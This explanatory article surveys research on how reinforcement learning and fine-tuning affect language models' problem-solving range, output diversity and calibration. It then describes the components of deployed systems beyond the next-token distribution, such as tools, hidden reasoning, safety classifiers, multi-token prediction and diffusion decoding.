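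The combined responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so four per cent is roughly 250 tokens in each, and every borrowed token changes the context for everything the base model writes afterwards. In principle, a few tokens could contain a complete answer, because a number from 0 to 999 takes about ten bits and one token can supply up to 17. There is no sign that this happened on a large scale, since only 2.2 per cent of the replacements in a sample of successful responses were numbers. About three quarters were ordinary words, many of them paraphrases.

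Every combined response began with "Alright", which is how the trained model usually opened. Forcing the base model to begin with that word and letting it write the rest raised its accuracy to 13.23 per cent. That single token produced 35 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning, presumably because solutions that begin this way in the pretraining text tend to be careful. The figure is somewhat unreliable, since forcing "Alright, I" gave an accuracy of only 11.61 per cent, and the base model's own accuracy varied between about 8.2 and 10.3 per cent from run to run.

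The later replacements contributed more, adding another 5.2 points after the same opening. Avoiding unlucky draws does not fully explain this gain, because accuracy was only 14.74 per cent when the program used the base model's own top token at the positions of disagreement.

The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times, so Zhang and colleagues tried inserting the word automatically into the base model's responses. Inserting it when the base model began a section header right after a formula lowered accuracy to 4.48 per cent. Inserting it whenever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens gave 6.25 per cent. Training had apparently changed when the model stops to check, which a fixed rule can't reproduce. The experiments don't show whether the base model already represented that a check was needed.

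The combination also did well with many attempts. The table shows pass@k in per cent for the 4B model on the 120 problems.

| Attempts per problem | Base | Reinforcement learning | Base with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The trained model's lead disappears at 256 attempts, as the sharpening account predicts. But its token choices are still useful there, because the combination solves about six percentage points more problems than the trained model alone. Mixing complete responses from the two models in a proportion that gave the same single-attempt accuracy reached only 61.45 per cent. The combination's lead over the base model is less certain, because its range includes zero, and the combination requires running both models at every step. Even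 so, a trained model's own pass@k can understate the value of what it learned.

### The case for expansion

Those who think reinforcement learning adds abilities argue that the usual experiments train too briefly or on the wrong problems. Du and colleagues cite *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, as evidence that prolonged training can extend the range of problems a model solves. Du and colleagues' own experiment gives some support for longer training. About 86 per cent of the growth in the strengthened features came within the first 50 steps, when the gains were mostly in formatting. When they later restarted training from an apparent plateau and continued for 2,000 steps, the model got more problems right, with accuracy regardless of format rising from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent.

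However, this improvement is in single-attempt accuracy, and Du and colleagues did not test whether the untrained model could solve the same problems with more samples. The result shows that a short training run can miss real gains in accuracy, which is a weaker claim than that reinforcement learning adds new abilities.

Cai and colleagues addressed the problem of groups in which every answer fails. In each of three rounds, the current model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, and the researchers sort the problems by how many attempts the first success took. A stronger model then writes worked solutions for 20 to 43 problems that the current model solves rarely or not at all. The researchers use these solutions for supervised fine-tuning, then continue GRPO on a range of problems chosen to be hard but not impossible for the model.

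Across five models and three tests, this retraining raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points. In 538 cases, a starting model had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem, and the retrained model succeeded in 226 of them. Some of these successes may be luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail a batch of 256 more often than not and might succeed in the next. But far fewer cases went from solved to unsolved. The number of unsolved cases fell to 350, which implies that only 38 were newly unsolved.

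The results don't isolate what reinforcement learning added, because the worked solutions came from another model and the experiment did not include a version with the fine-tuning alone. Some starting scores were also surprisingly low. Qwen3 8B solved about 20 per cent of MATH-500 at the first attempt in these tests, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 76 per cent for the base version of that model under different settings. If a model often fails to deliver an answer it can work out, learning to finish and format its responses can raise its score a lot, even at 256 attempts.

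### Starting from an unfinished base model

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, saving copies along the way. They then applied reinforcement learning directly to these unfinished copies. In this stage, the copies learned only from their own attempts and a reward for correct, properly formatted answers.

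Reinforcement learning applied directly to a model pretrained on just 4 billion tokens raised its single-attempt accuracy on grade-school mathematics from about 2 to about 18 per cent. It also raised pass@32, the share of problems solved within 32 attempts. In models that first received supervised fine-tuning, the fine-tuning greatly raised pass@32, and reinforcement learning then raised single-attempt accuracy but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that this pattern, called sharpening, results from the earlier fine-tuning rather than from reinforcement learning itself. They argue that a model has less left to discover after fine-tuning on solutions to the same questions.

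The rise in pass@32 is good evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than reorder a few common answers. But the conclusion about fine-tuning seems too strong. Zhang and colleagues also started reinforcement learning directly from a base model, as did Yue and colleagues for some of their models. Zhang and colleagues' trained model led at every point up to 128 attempts, then lost its lead at 256. If they had stopped at 32 attempts, their result would have counted as a case of expansion.

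Learning the task's format may account for part of the gain here too. The early copies could not reliably follow an instruction to answer a question, so the researchers tested them with eight solved examples in the prompt, while the trained versions needed none. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pretraining, some runs of the method also did not improve, and the reported results come from those that did.

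On competition problems, direct reinforcement learning was less effective. Adding 10 billion tokens of math-rich text to the pretraining made the gain much larger. Enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters raised its starting accuracy but not the gain. In general, copies that solved more problems before reinforcement learning also solved more after it. This agrees with Clay and colleagues' film-quotation experiments, in which models whose starting probability was close to zero never received the reward.

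Bansal and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on worked solutions, using a dataset with about 23 solutions per problem. Fine-tuning on one solution per problem gave lower single-attempt accuracy than direct reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on all the solutions gave better results at 8 and 32 attempts. Varied, good solutions, when they are available, can therefore expand the range of problems a model can solve more than its own exploration does.

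### New solutions from familiar steps

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps in a row and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95 per cent, the model will complete the solution about 36 per cent of the time. The base model often got each step right, but it would almost never produce the complete solution in the 256 or 512 attempts these studies allow.

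Reinforcement learning can make a practically impossible problem solvable by sharpening, or making more likely, the individual steps the model can already take. The full solution is too rare to be rewarded at the start, but training can reach it if easier problems or partial rewards reinforce the same steps first. Lifan Yuan and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models learn new skills this way, by composing old ones.

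The example also shows why a base model's success on 29 easy problems does not settle whether reinforcement learning adds abilities on problems with long solutions. The same improvement in each step has a greater effect when the solution is longer. With 200 steps, raising the reliability of each step from 90 to 99 per cent raises the chance of success from about one in 1.4 billion to 13 per cent.

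### How far the results carry

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems with short answers that a program can check. The models' responses were at most a few thousand tokens long. Bansal and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold at the scale of the leading systems.

Reinforcement learning should still depend on occasional success in larger models. But a stronger base model occasionally solves harder problems, and training on those can help it start solving still harder ones. The limit that a small model reaches on AIME after one training run is therefore weak evidence of where a frontier system would stop improving.

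The pass@k comparison becomes impractical for long work. Claude's August 2026 improvement of a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis took 31 million output tokens. Repeating it 256 times with the corresponding base model would take about 8 billion, and that model might not be able to organise such work at all. Outside researchers also cannot make the comparison, because the leading companies do not release the base models behind their main systems. A successful proof alone is not enough to determine how much reinforcement learning contributed, because these systems also benefit from larger base models, programs that check their work, and several copies working together.

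## What happens to variety and confidence after fine-tuning?

Fine-tuned models usually give better answers than their base models, but their answers to any one request tend to be more alike. A severe loss of variety is called mode collapse, because a few outputs (the modes, or peaks, of the distribution) take most of the probability. This loss is one reason a fine-tuned model can solve fewer problems than its base model when both get hundreds of attempts at each problem. Fine-tuning can also weaken the link between the probability a model gives an answer and how often such answers are right.

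### Measuring variety

Suppose a model asked for a joke about coffee tells one joke 70 per cent of the time and three others 10 per cent of the time each. The entropy of this distribution is 0.94. Since *e*<sup>0.94</sup> is about 2.6, the model has as much variety as one that chooses equally among 2.6 jokes. Another measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses are the same:

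$$C(P) = \sum_y P(y)^2$$

Here it is 0.52, so the effective number of jokes is 1/0.52, or about 1.9. This figure is lower because squaring gives more weight to the most common joke.

Long texts almost never match exactly, so researchers usually compare their meanings. An embedding model turns each response into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the responses are. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. Counting distinct words and phrases is simpler but can mislead. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared stories from a base model and its trained version. The trained model's stories used more varied phrases, with the score for distinct phrases rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but they were more alike in meaning, with the average distance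 falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

### Which stage reduces it

Karouzos and colleagues used Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after every training stage. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming and stories. The Think and Instruct versions went through the same three stages with different data, while RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much each stage changed the average distance in meaning, as a percentage of the base model's level.

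| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, which probably explains why its variety collapsed early. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and then learned from examples from more sources. On a typical task, it regained 40 per cent of the lost variety before preference training removed much of it again. So how much variety a training stage removes depends on its data as well as its method. Making the Think models answer without their chain of thought lowered accuracy and brought back almost no variety.

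Some of the variety that fine-tuning removes comes from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38 per cent of the drop in variety remained on a set of short programming tasks, but 83 per cent remained on a test of following instructions. In story-writing, a judge model chose the Think and Instruct versions over the base model more than 97 per cent of the time, even though their stories were much more alike.

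Other models also lose variety during both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the variety of poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, which fell from 45.4 per cent in the base model to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after preference training. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that variety fell at every stage in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, including the final reinforcement learning. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. In one comparison, it fell from 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning to 2.17 after DPO and 2.19 after PPO. These differences compound with length, so over 100 tokens, going from 2.35 to 2.17 divides the number of plausible texts by almost 3,000.

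### Elias and the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models from different developers for 20,000 stories, using prompts such as "Write a story". At least one of the same eleven words appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51 per cent and the name "Elias" in 26.5 per cent. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

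Only one of the four models, from the OLMo 3 family, has public training data. Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in the data used after pretraining, and under 4 per cent contained any of the eleven words. The share was 3.0 per cent in the supervised examples, 8.0 per cent in the preferred responses used for preference training, and 10.9 per cent in the reinforcement learning data. Even the highest share is far below that in the model's own stories, so the model cannot just be reproducing the words as often as they appear in this data. Many of the other stories involved copyrighted characters or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models towards the safest stories, but they did not test this.

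Banning the familiar names does little good. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. When given a list of banned names, the models settled on new favorites, and fewer than half as many of the names were ones real people have.

### Similar answers from different models

The lighthouse stories came from competing companies' models, which suggests that models also resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests and examined 25 models in detail. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

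These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers would normally be. For reference, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and some vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the average for the least similar pairs of models. Between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. Same-request pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, though less than the raw scores suggest.

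The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* was a request for a metaphor about time. The answers appeared to form two clusters, "river" and "weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude label the comparison in each answer from 43 of the original study's models. Rivers appeared in 90.2 per cent of answers and weaving in only 3.3 per cent, and many other ideas appeared more rarely. The answers were strongly concentrated, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people would do so if given the same request.

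### Why variety falls

Zhang and colleagues blame the people who rate responses. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, the learned reward contains a bonus for text that the starting model $P_0$ already finds likely:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log P_0(y)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the response and α is the strength of this "typicality bias". (The full model also has a noise term.) Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty β gives

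$$P^*(y) \propto P_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

The second factor is the same for equally good responses, so among them training raises each starting probability to a power above 1. This is whole-text sharpening again, with the raters supplying the bonus, and it can turn a slight initial preference into a dominant one. Suppose a story could use any of 99 equally suitable names, one with a starting probability of 2 per cent and the others with 1 per cent each. With an exponent of 7, the most likely name's probability rises to 57 per cent.

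Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias by checking whether, in 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct, the more typical response scored higher for helpfulness. It did, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality. This estimate doesn't give the size of the exponent in the formula, because it uses the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response. Equally correct responses can also differ in clarity, and raters may have good reason to prefer the clearer one. Rater bias also can't explain losses of variety before preference training, and Tulu 3 had already lost more than half its variety by then.

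Another proposed cause is the reward objective itself. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward concentrates probability on a few outcomes and that a KL penalty only weakens this effect. In the earlier example without a penalty, the more common of two right answers to 17 × 6 gained probability over the other in this way. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, so that a rare success counts for more. Each outcome's probability then becomes proportional to its reward, and two equally good answers end up equally likely. RL-Zero kept 93 per cent of its variety, which suggests that the effect is weak on tasks the reward doesn't cover. On grade-school mathematics, where a program can check the answers, reinforcement learning removed 37 per cent of the base model's variety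 from the Instruct version.

Chat templates, which mark the user's and assistant's turns, may also reduce variety. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that tuned models gave answers less varied in meaning and topic with these rigid templates than with a simpler prompt. A likely reason is that the markers appear mainly in fine-tuning data, so they steer the model towards the kind of answer found in that data.

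### Too uniform or too varied

Supervised fine-tuning favors matching the examples, including their variety, so how varied a tuned model's output is should depend on how varied the examples are. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that the variety of stories from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models increased with model size for base models but decreased with size for tuned ones. In their own training runs, variety also fell as the number of examples grew and as the model fitted them more closely. They attribute this to the examples covering a narrow range of topics, which larger models learned to match more closely.

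One remedy for the loss of variety is to have the model write a short description of the topic and content before the text. Fine-tuning then trains the response but not the choice of description, so the descriptions keep the variety learned in pretraining. For stories, this closed about 85 per cent of the gap in variety between a fine-tuned 2.5-billion-parameter model and its base model.

Examples from a varied population have the opposite effect. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared a model's collision probability with that of the people it should imitate:

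$$R = \frac{C(Q)}{C(P)}$$

where *Q* is the model's distribution and *P* the people's. A ratio above 1 means that the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 that it is too varied. They asked four small instruction-tuned models to answer questions from three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three of the models began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples of real people's answers, all four models had median ratios within 10 per cent of 1 on all three surveys. Smaller amounts could do harm, however. The fourth model started closest to 1, but early fine-tuning pushed its ratio on one survey up to 2.22 before it recovered.

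On programming problems, the two Gemma models wrote programs that were more alike than people's, while the two Qwen models' programs were more varied. Fine-tuning on people's accepted solutions moved both pairs closer to the human level. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that

$$|C(P) - C(Q)| \le \sqrt{D(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

Training can remove the part of the loss that comes from the KL divergence on the right, so a model that fits its target well enough must also match the target's variety. For example, a divergence of 0.01 limits the gap to 0.1. The guarantee is weak for long texts because divergences add up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 200-token response has a total divergence of 2, which is too large for the bound to limit the gap.

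Adding training examples made Springer's models less varied and moved the variety of Skobelev's models towards the human level. Both results fit the idea that a model trained on enough examples takes on their variety, whether narrow or wide.

### Why a higher temperature often fails

A high temperature can restore variety by flattening the next-token distribution, but it also makes unsuitable tokens more likely. Suppose ten tokens would continue a story well, and a model gives one of them a probability of 90 per cent and the other nine 1 per cent each. The remaining 1 per cent is spread evenly over 10,000 unsuitable tokens. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the total probability of the other nine suitable tokens from 9 to 18 per cent, but it increases that of the unsuitable ones from 1 to 43 per cent.

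Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, describe this as a fault in the shape of the distribution, which is too steep at the top and has a long tail of mostly bad tokens. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the loss of variety compounds with each point where several next tokens are valid. If a text has *m* such points and almost every output must be valid, its variety can be at most about 1/2<sup>*m*</sup> of the maximum, or about a thousandth when *m* is ten.

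Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested whether truncation can separate good next tokens from bad ones. They took many possible next tokens in a story by a Qwen model, had the model complete the text after each, and asked a judge model whether the result made sense. Some good tokens ranked far down the list, mixed with bad ones, so no cutoff could keep them without also letting in bad ones. Across several open-ended requests, choosing only tokens the judge had approved for the first two steps gave a variety score of 0.40. This compares with 0.33 for top-k and 0.25 for plain sampling, each at its best settings that kept at least 80 per cent of outputs valid. Scores varied widely between prompts.

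On simpler tasks, a model can rank tokens well and still give answers that lack variety. When Llama 3.1 8B had to name a US state, it ranked all the valid tokens above the invalid ones, so a cutoff exactly between the two groups, with a suitable temperature, gave full variety and no invalid answers. Ordinary truncation rules did worse because they only estimate where the valid tokens end.

### Asking for several answers at once

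Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalised sampling. For example, instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five, with a probability for each. They argue that even a collapsed model gives the most typical response to each request, so a request for one joke gets the most typical joke, while a request for a set of jokes with probabilities gets a set that resembles the range in the pretraining text.

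In creative writing, this raised measured variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of direct requests. For Tulu 3's poems after preference training, the score was about 30 per cent instead of 10.8. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), with these averages:

| Task | One response per request | A list of responses | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
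| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, almost all of the gain came from asking for a list. The model can avoid repeating itself in a list because each item is part of the context for the next, whereas separate requests produce independent draws. For poems and stories, asking for probabilities seems to add to the gain.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no such advantage on simple questions with many right answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, a plain request for all the answers covered 92.8 per cent of the possibilities, while the original verbalised sampling prompt covered 77.6 per cent. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 89.3 per cent. Results were more encouraging for names in fiction. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had models write a story with blanks for the names, then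 propose several sets of names with probabilities. This reduced the chance that two characters share a name by 89 per cent on average. When they also penalised names that had already become common, the chance fell from 7.3 to 0.4 per cent.

The model generates the stated probabilities as text, so they need not match its next-token distribution, but they can still be informative. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, its average figures were close to how often each state's name occurs in a large collection of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

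Changing the wording of a request can also increase variety, though perhaps less than it appears to. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors with instructions such as writing as a poet who avoids clichés. Embedding measures of variety rose sharply, and the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48 to about 35 per cent. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

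### From forecasts to choices

A base model's probabilities are forecasts of text. If it gives "A" a probability of 0.7 after many similar exam questions, "A" should follow about 70 per cent of the time, and if the text usually gives correct answers, "A" will also be correct about that often. Calibration is this agreement between probabilities and outcomes. A common way to measure it is to sort answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps:

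$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where group *b* contains $n_b$ of the *n* answers. If a model is 90 per cent confident in every answer and right 70 per cent of the time, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2.

Suppose "A" is right in a fraction *q* of indistinguishable questions and "B" is right in the rest. The next-token loss is lowest when the model gives "A" a probability *p* equal to *q*, so it encourages calibration. If a right answer instead earns a reward of 1, the average reward is

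$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

The expected reward rises with *p* whenever *q* is above one half, so the best choice is *p* = 1. A KL penalty only softens the effect. With *q* = 0.7, a calibrated starting model and β = 0.1, the optimum gives "A" a probability of 0.992, although "A" is still right only 70 per cent of the time. After reward training, the probabilities are a policy for how often to give each answer, and a policy that earns high rewards need not be a calibrated forecast.

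In the best-known example, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the base model was well calibrated, and training after pretraining made its calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that this can happen even while accuracy improves.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared versions of Mistral 7B from different stages of training, counting differently worded answers with the same meaning as one answer. The base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the argument about losses, since only the first two had trained purely on next-token prediction. But on mathematics, base models were calibrated only when they answered immediately, not when they reasoned first. Before a model has worked out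 its answer, it may not have a good estimate of which answer it will reach.

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can also make calibration substantially worse, perhaps because the test questions differ from the fine-tuning examples. Label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability for tokens other than the one in the example, reduced calibration error with little loss of accuracy. Not every base model is well calibrated before fine-tuning. Three in that study had calibration errors from 0.02 to 0.15 across two tests.

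The wording and format of a prompt also affect a tuned model's answers and its measured confidence. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that rephrasing a question changed the answers of the chat version of Llama 2 more than those of the base version. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested tuned models only in the chat format, where a reply often opens with a word such as "Sure", so the first token's probability is a poor guide to the answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that tuned models are also more confident in an answer when the chat presents it as their own than when the user supplies it.

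Scoring rules add to the problem by rewarding guesses. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right does better on average, scoring 0.1. If a wrong answer lost a quarter of a point, the same guess would average −0.125, which is worse than the zero for "I don't know".

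## What in today's systems lies outside the next-token distribution?

Applications such as Claude and ChatGPT contain programs besides the model and its sampler, some of which can override the model's output. A few recent models also differ from plain next-token predictors by predicting several tokens ahead, revising tokens already in place, or reasoning without tokens.

### One request, from prompt to answer

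Suppose a user asks a programming assistant built on Claude Fable 5.2 to find out why a test fails. The application sends the server the developer's instructions, a description of each available tool and the conversation so far, and the server turns them into one sequence of tokens. An instruction to answer briefly changes the context so that short answers become more probable, just as the sample exchanges made a base model act as a chatbot.

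Fable 5.2 reasons before it answers, and developers can't switch this off. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the reasoning is generated text like the answer, but no setting returns it in full. Developers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. By default they get only an encrypted copy, which the application sends back with the next message so that the server can restore the reasoning to the prompt. The conversation on the screen is only part of the text each prediction is based on, so someone with the weights and that conversation could not recompute the model's probabilities.

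Hidden reasoning also changes what the probability of an answer means. If *x* is the request, *r* a possible reasoning text and *y* the answer, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r)$$

Suppose a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the answer always matches the reasoning. If the reasoning reaches 102 in 80 per cent of samples and 112 in the rest, the model answers "102" with a probability of 0.8. But once the reasoning is written, the next-token distribution for the answer gives "102" a probability of either 1 or 0.

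To run the failing test, the model writes a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything itself. The application runs the test, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating until the model stops writing tool requests. For web searches and some other tools, Anthropic's servers run a similar loop. Anthropic also trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with its standard tools, such as a file editor, so the model calls these more reliably than equivalent tools with unfamiliar definitions.

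Tool results, unlike the sampler's draws, bring in information from outside the model. An error message from a failed test, for example, comes from the user's program, and the model conditions on it even if it would have given that message a probability near zero. GPT-6 can receive new text while it works, since OpenAI lets it continue reasoning while a tool runs and lets users send corrections before it has finished. A tool's effects, such as sending an email or overwriting a file, depend on the software that carries out the request.

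A safety classifier can stop generation before the first token or partway through an answer. The blocked categories in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* include cyberattacks, biological harm and attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Anthropic distinguishes these blocks from refusals by the model itself. Preference training can make a refusal the model's most probable reply, but a classifier can block text even when the model gives it a high probability.

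Developers can have the server retry most blocked requests on another model, which is Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5 for Fable 5.2. If part of the answer has already appeared on the screen, the second model continues from that part without the first model's hidden reasoning, so a single answer can contain text from two different distributions. For about an hour afterward, new messages in that conversation usually go straight to the second model.

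Fable 5.2 can also start other model instances, called subagents. Anthropic observed it using them to review its own work at high effort settings, on tasks where Fable 5.1 did not. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, each subagent has its own context and instructions and returns only a summary. This separation may help a reviewer, because mistakes in a model's context can make further mistakes more likely.

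Classifiers, the program that summarises the reasoning, and the switch to another model all lie outside the main model's next-token distribution. No one could tell from a complete record of Fable 5.2's next-token distributions when a classifier intervenes or what the second model then writes. Instructions, tool results and subagents' summaries, however, reach the main model as tokens, so they change its input but not the function that computes the distribution.

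### Training on later tokens too

Many recent models train on more than the next token. In multi-token prediction, small modules attached to the end of the network predict the tokens after it, and their errors count towards the loss with a reduced weight λ:

$$L = L_{\text{next}} + \lambda \sum_k L_k$$

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports a weight of 0.3 for one extra prediction module, reduced to 0.1 late in pretraining. The extra predictions improved results across benchmarks, most of all on reasoning tasks. This may be because training a network to also predict a later token encourages it to represent that token early.

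The main output is still an ordinary next-token distribution. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers remove the extra module when the model Mellum2 generates text normally, and removing it doesn't affect the main predictions. In their trial runs, the module added 7 per cent to training time, and the loss curves with and without it were nearly identical.

Other developers keep the modules to draft tokens for speculative decoding, which speeds up generation without changing the distribution of the text.

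Later draft tokens are less accurate, partly because the module was trained on true preceding tokens but has to build on its own predictions. *AngelSpec* (2026) describes how these errors accumulate with each further token. LeCun warned about a similar process, but here the main model rejects bad drafts before they enter the text. Training the module on its own predictions reduces the mismatch. Another remedy, used in GLM-5, is to train several modules with shared weights. *GLM-5* (2026) reports an average accepted length of 2.76 tokens for the model, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super also uses multi-token prediction, to improve the model and to speed up generation.

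So pretraining teaches these models more than next-token prediction, but each step still ends with a distribution over the next token.

### Filling in many positions at once

Diffusion language models don't generate text in left-to-right order. The simplest kind is trained on texts with a random share of the tokens hidden, and it predicts all the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To generate text, it starts with every position hidden, predicts all the tokens, keeps a few of them, and repeats the process for the remaining positions.

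Each pass returns a separate distribution for every open position. Multiplying these does not give the probability of the text, because the model could have filled the positions in many different orders and groupings. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, give a lower bound instead:

$$\log P(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{t}\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\frac{1}{t} \sum_{i \text{ hidden in } z} \log p(x_i \mid z)\right]$$

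Here *t* is a hiding rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and *z* is the text *x* with each token hidden with probability *t*. Dividing by *t* makes up for the smaller number of hidden tokens when the rate is low. Training raises this bound. Reinforcement learning is harder for diffusion models than for ordinary models because its usual methods need the probability of each sampled response, which a diffusion model can generally only estimate.

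Choosing several tokens in one pass can also produce tokens that don't fit together. Suppose "she sells" and "they sell" are equally likely and the model fills both positions at once. Each word has a probability of 0.5 in its position, so independent draws produce "she sell" or "they sells" half the time, even though both distributions are correct. Filling one position and running the network again avoids the problem but takes another pass. Practical samplers therefore begin with the positions where the model is most certain.

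In the simplest diffusion language models, a token stays fixed once the model has chosen it. Some newer samplers hide a few chosen tokens again so that the model can predict them again. In one comparison by Kuleshov and colleagues, increasing the number of steps from 1,024 to 4,096 raised such a sampler's text-quality score from 0.40 to 0.66. An ordinary left-to-right model scored 0.76, and diffusion without revision scored 0.04.

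Google's DiffusionGemma revises tokens in another way. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and can replace any of them at any step, so it can use later tokens in the block to correct an earlier mistake. After about twelve passes on average, the block is finished and no longer changes. The model then adds it to the context and starts the next one, generating blocks from left to right as an ordinary model generates tokens.

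More than tokens passes between these steps. As Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* describes, the model multiplies each position's probabilities by the token embeddings and feeds the result into the next pass. If the distribution at one position were the one from the running example, the vector would be

$$0.705\, e_{\text{mat}} + 0.259\, e_{\text{floor}} + 0.035\, e_{\text{moon}}$$

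where *e* stands for a token's embedding. The next pass thus receives the model's doubts as well as its current choice. In an ordinary model, a server can rebuild the key-value cache from the tokens alone. Halfway through a DiffusionGemma block, the tokens on the page are not enough to continue in the same way.

The gain in speed comes with some loss of accuracy. The speed measurements in the table are Google's, as reported in The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*, and the scores come from NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT*.

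| Measure | DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4, same size |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second for one user | 1,107 | 303 |
| MMLU Pro, a broad knowledge exam (%) | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| AIME 2026, competition mathematics (%) | 69.1 | 88.3 |

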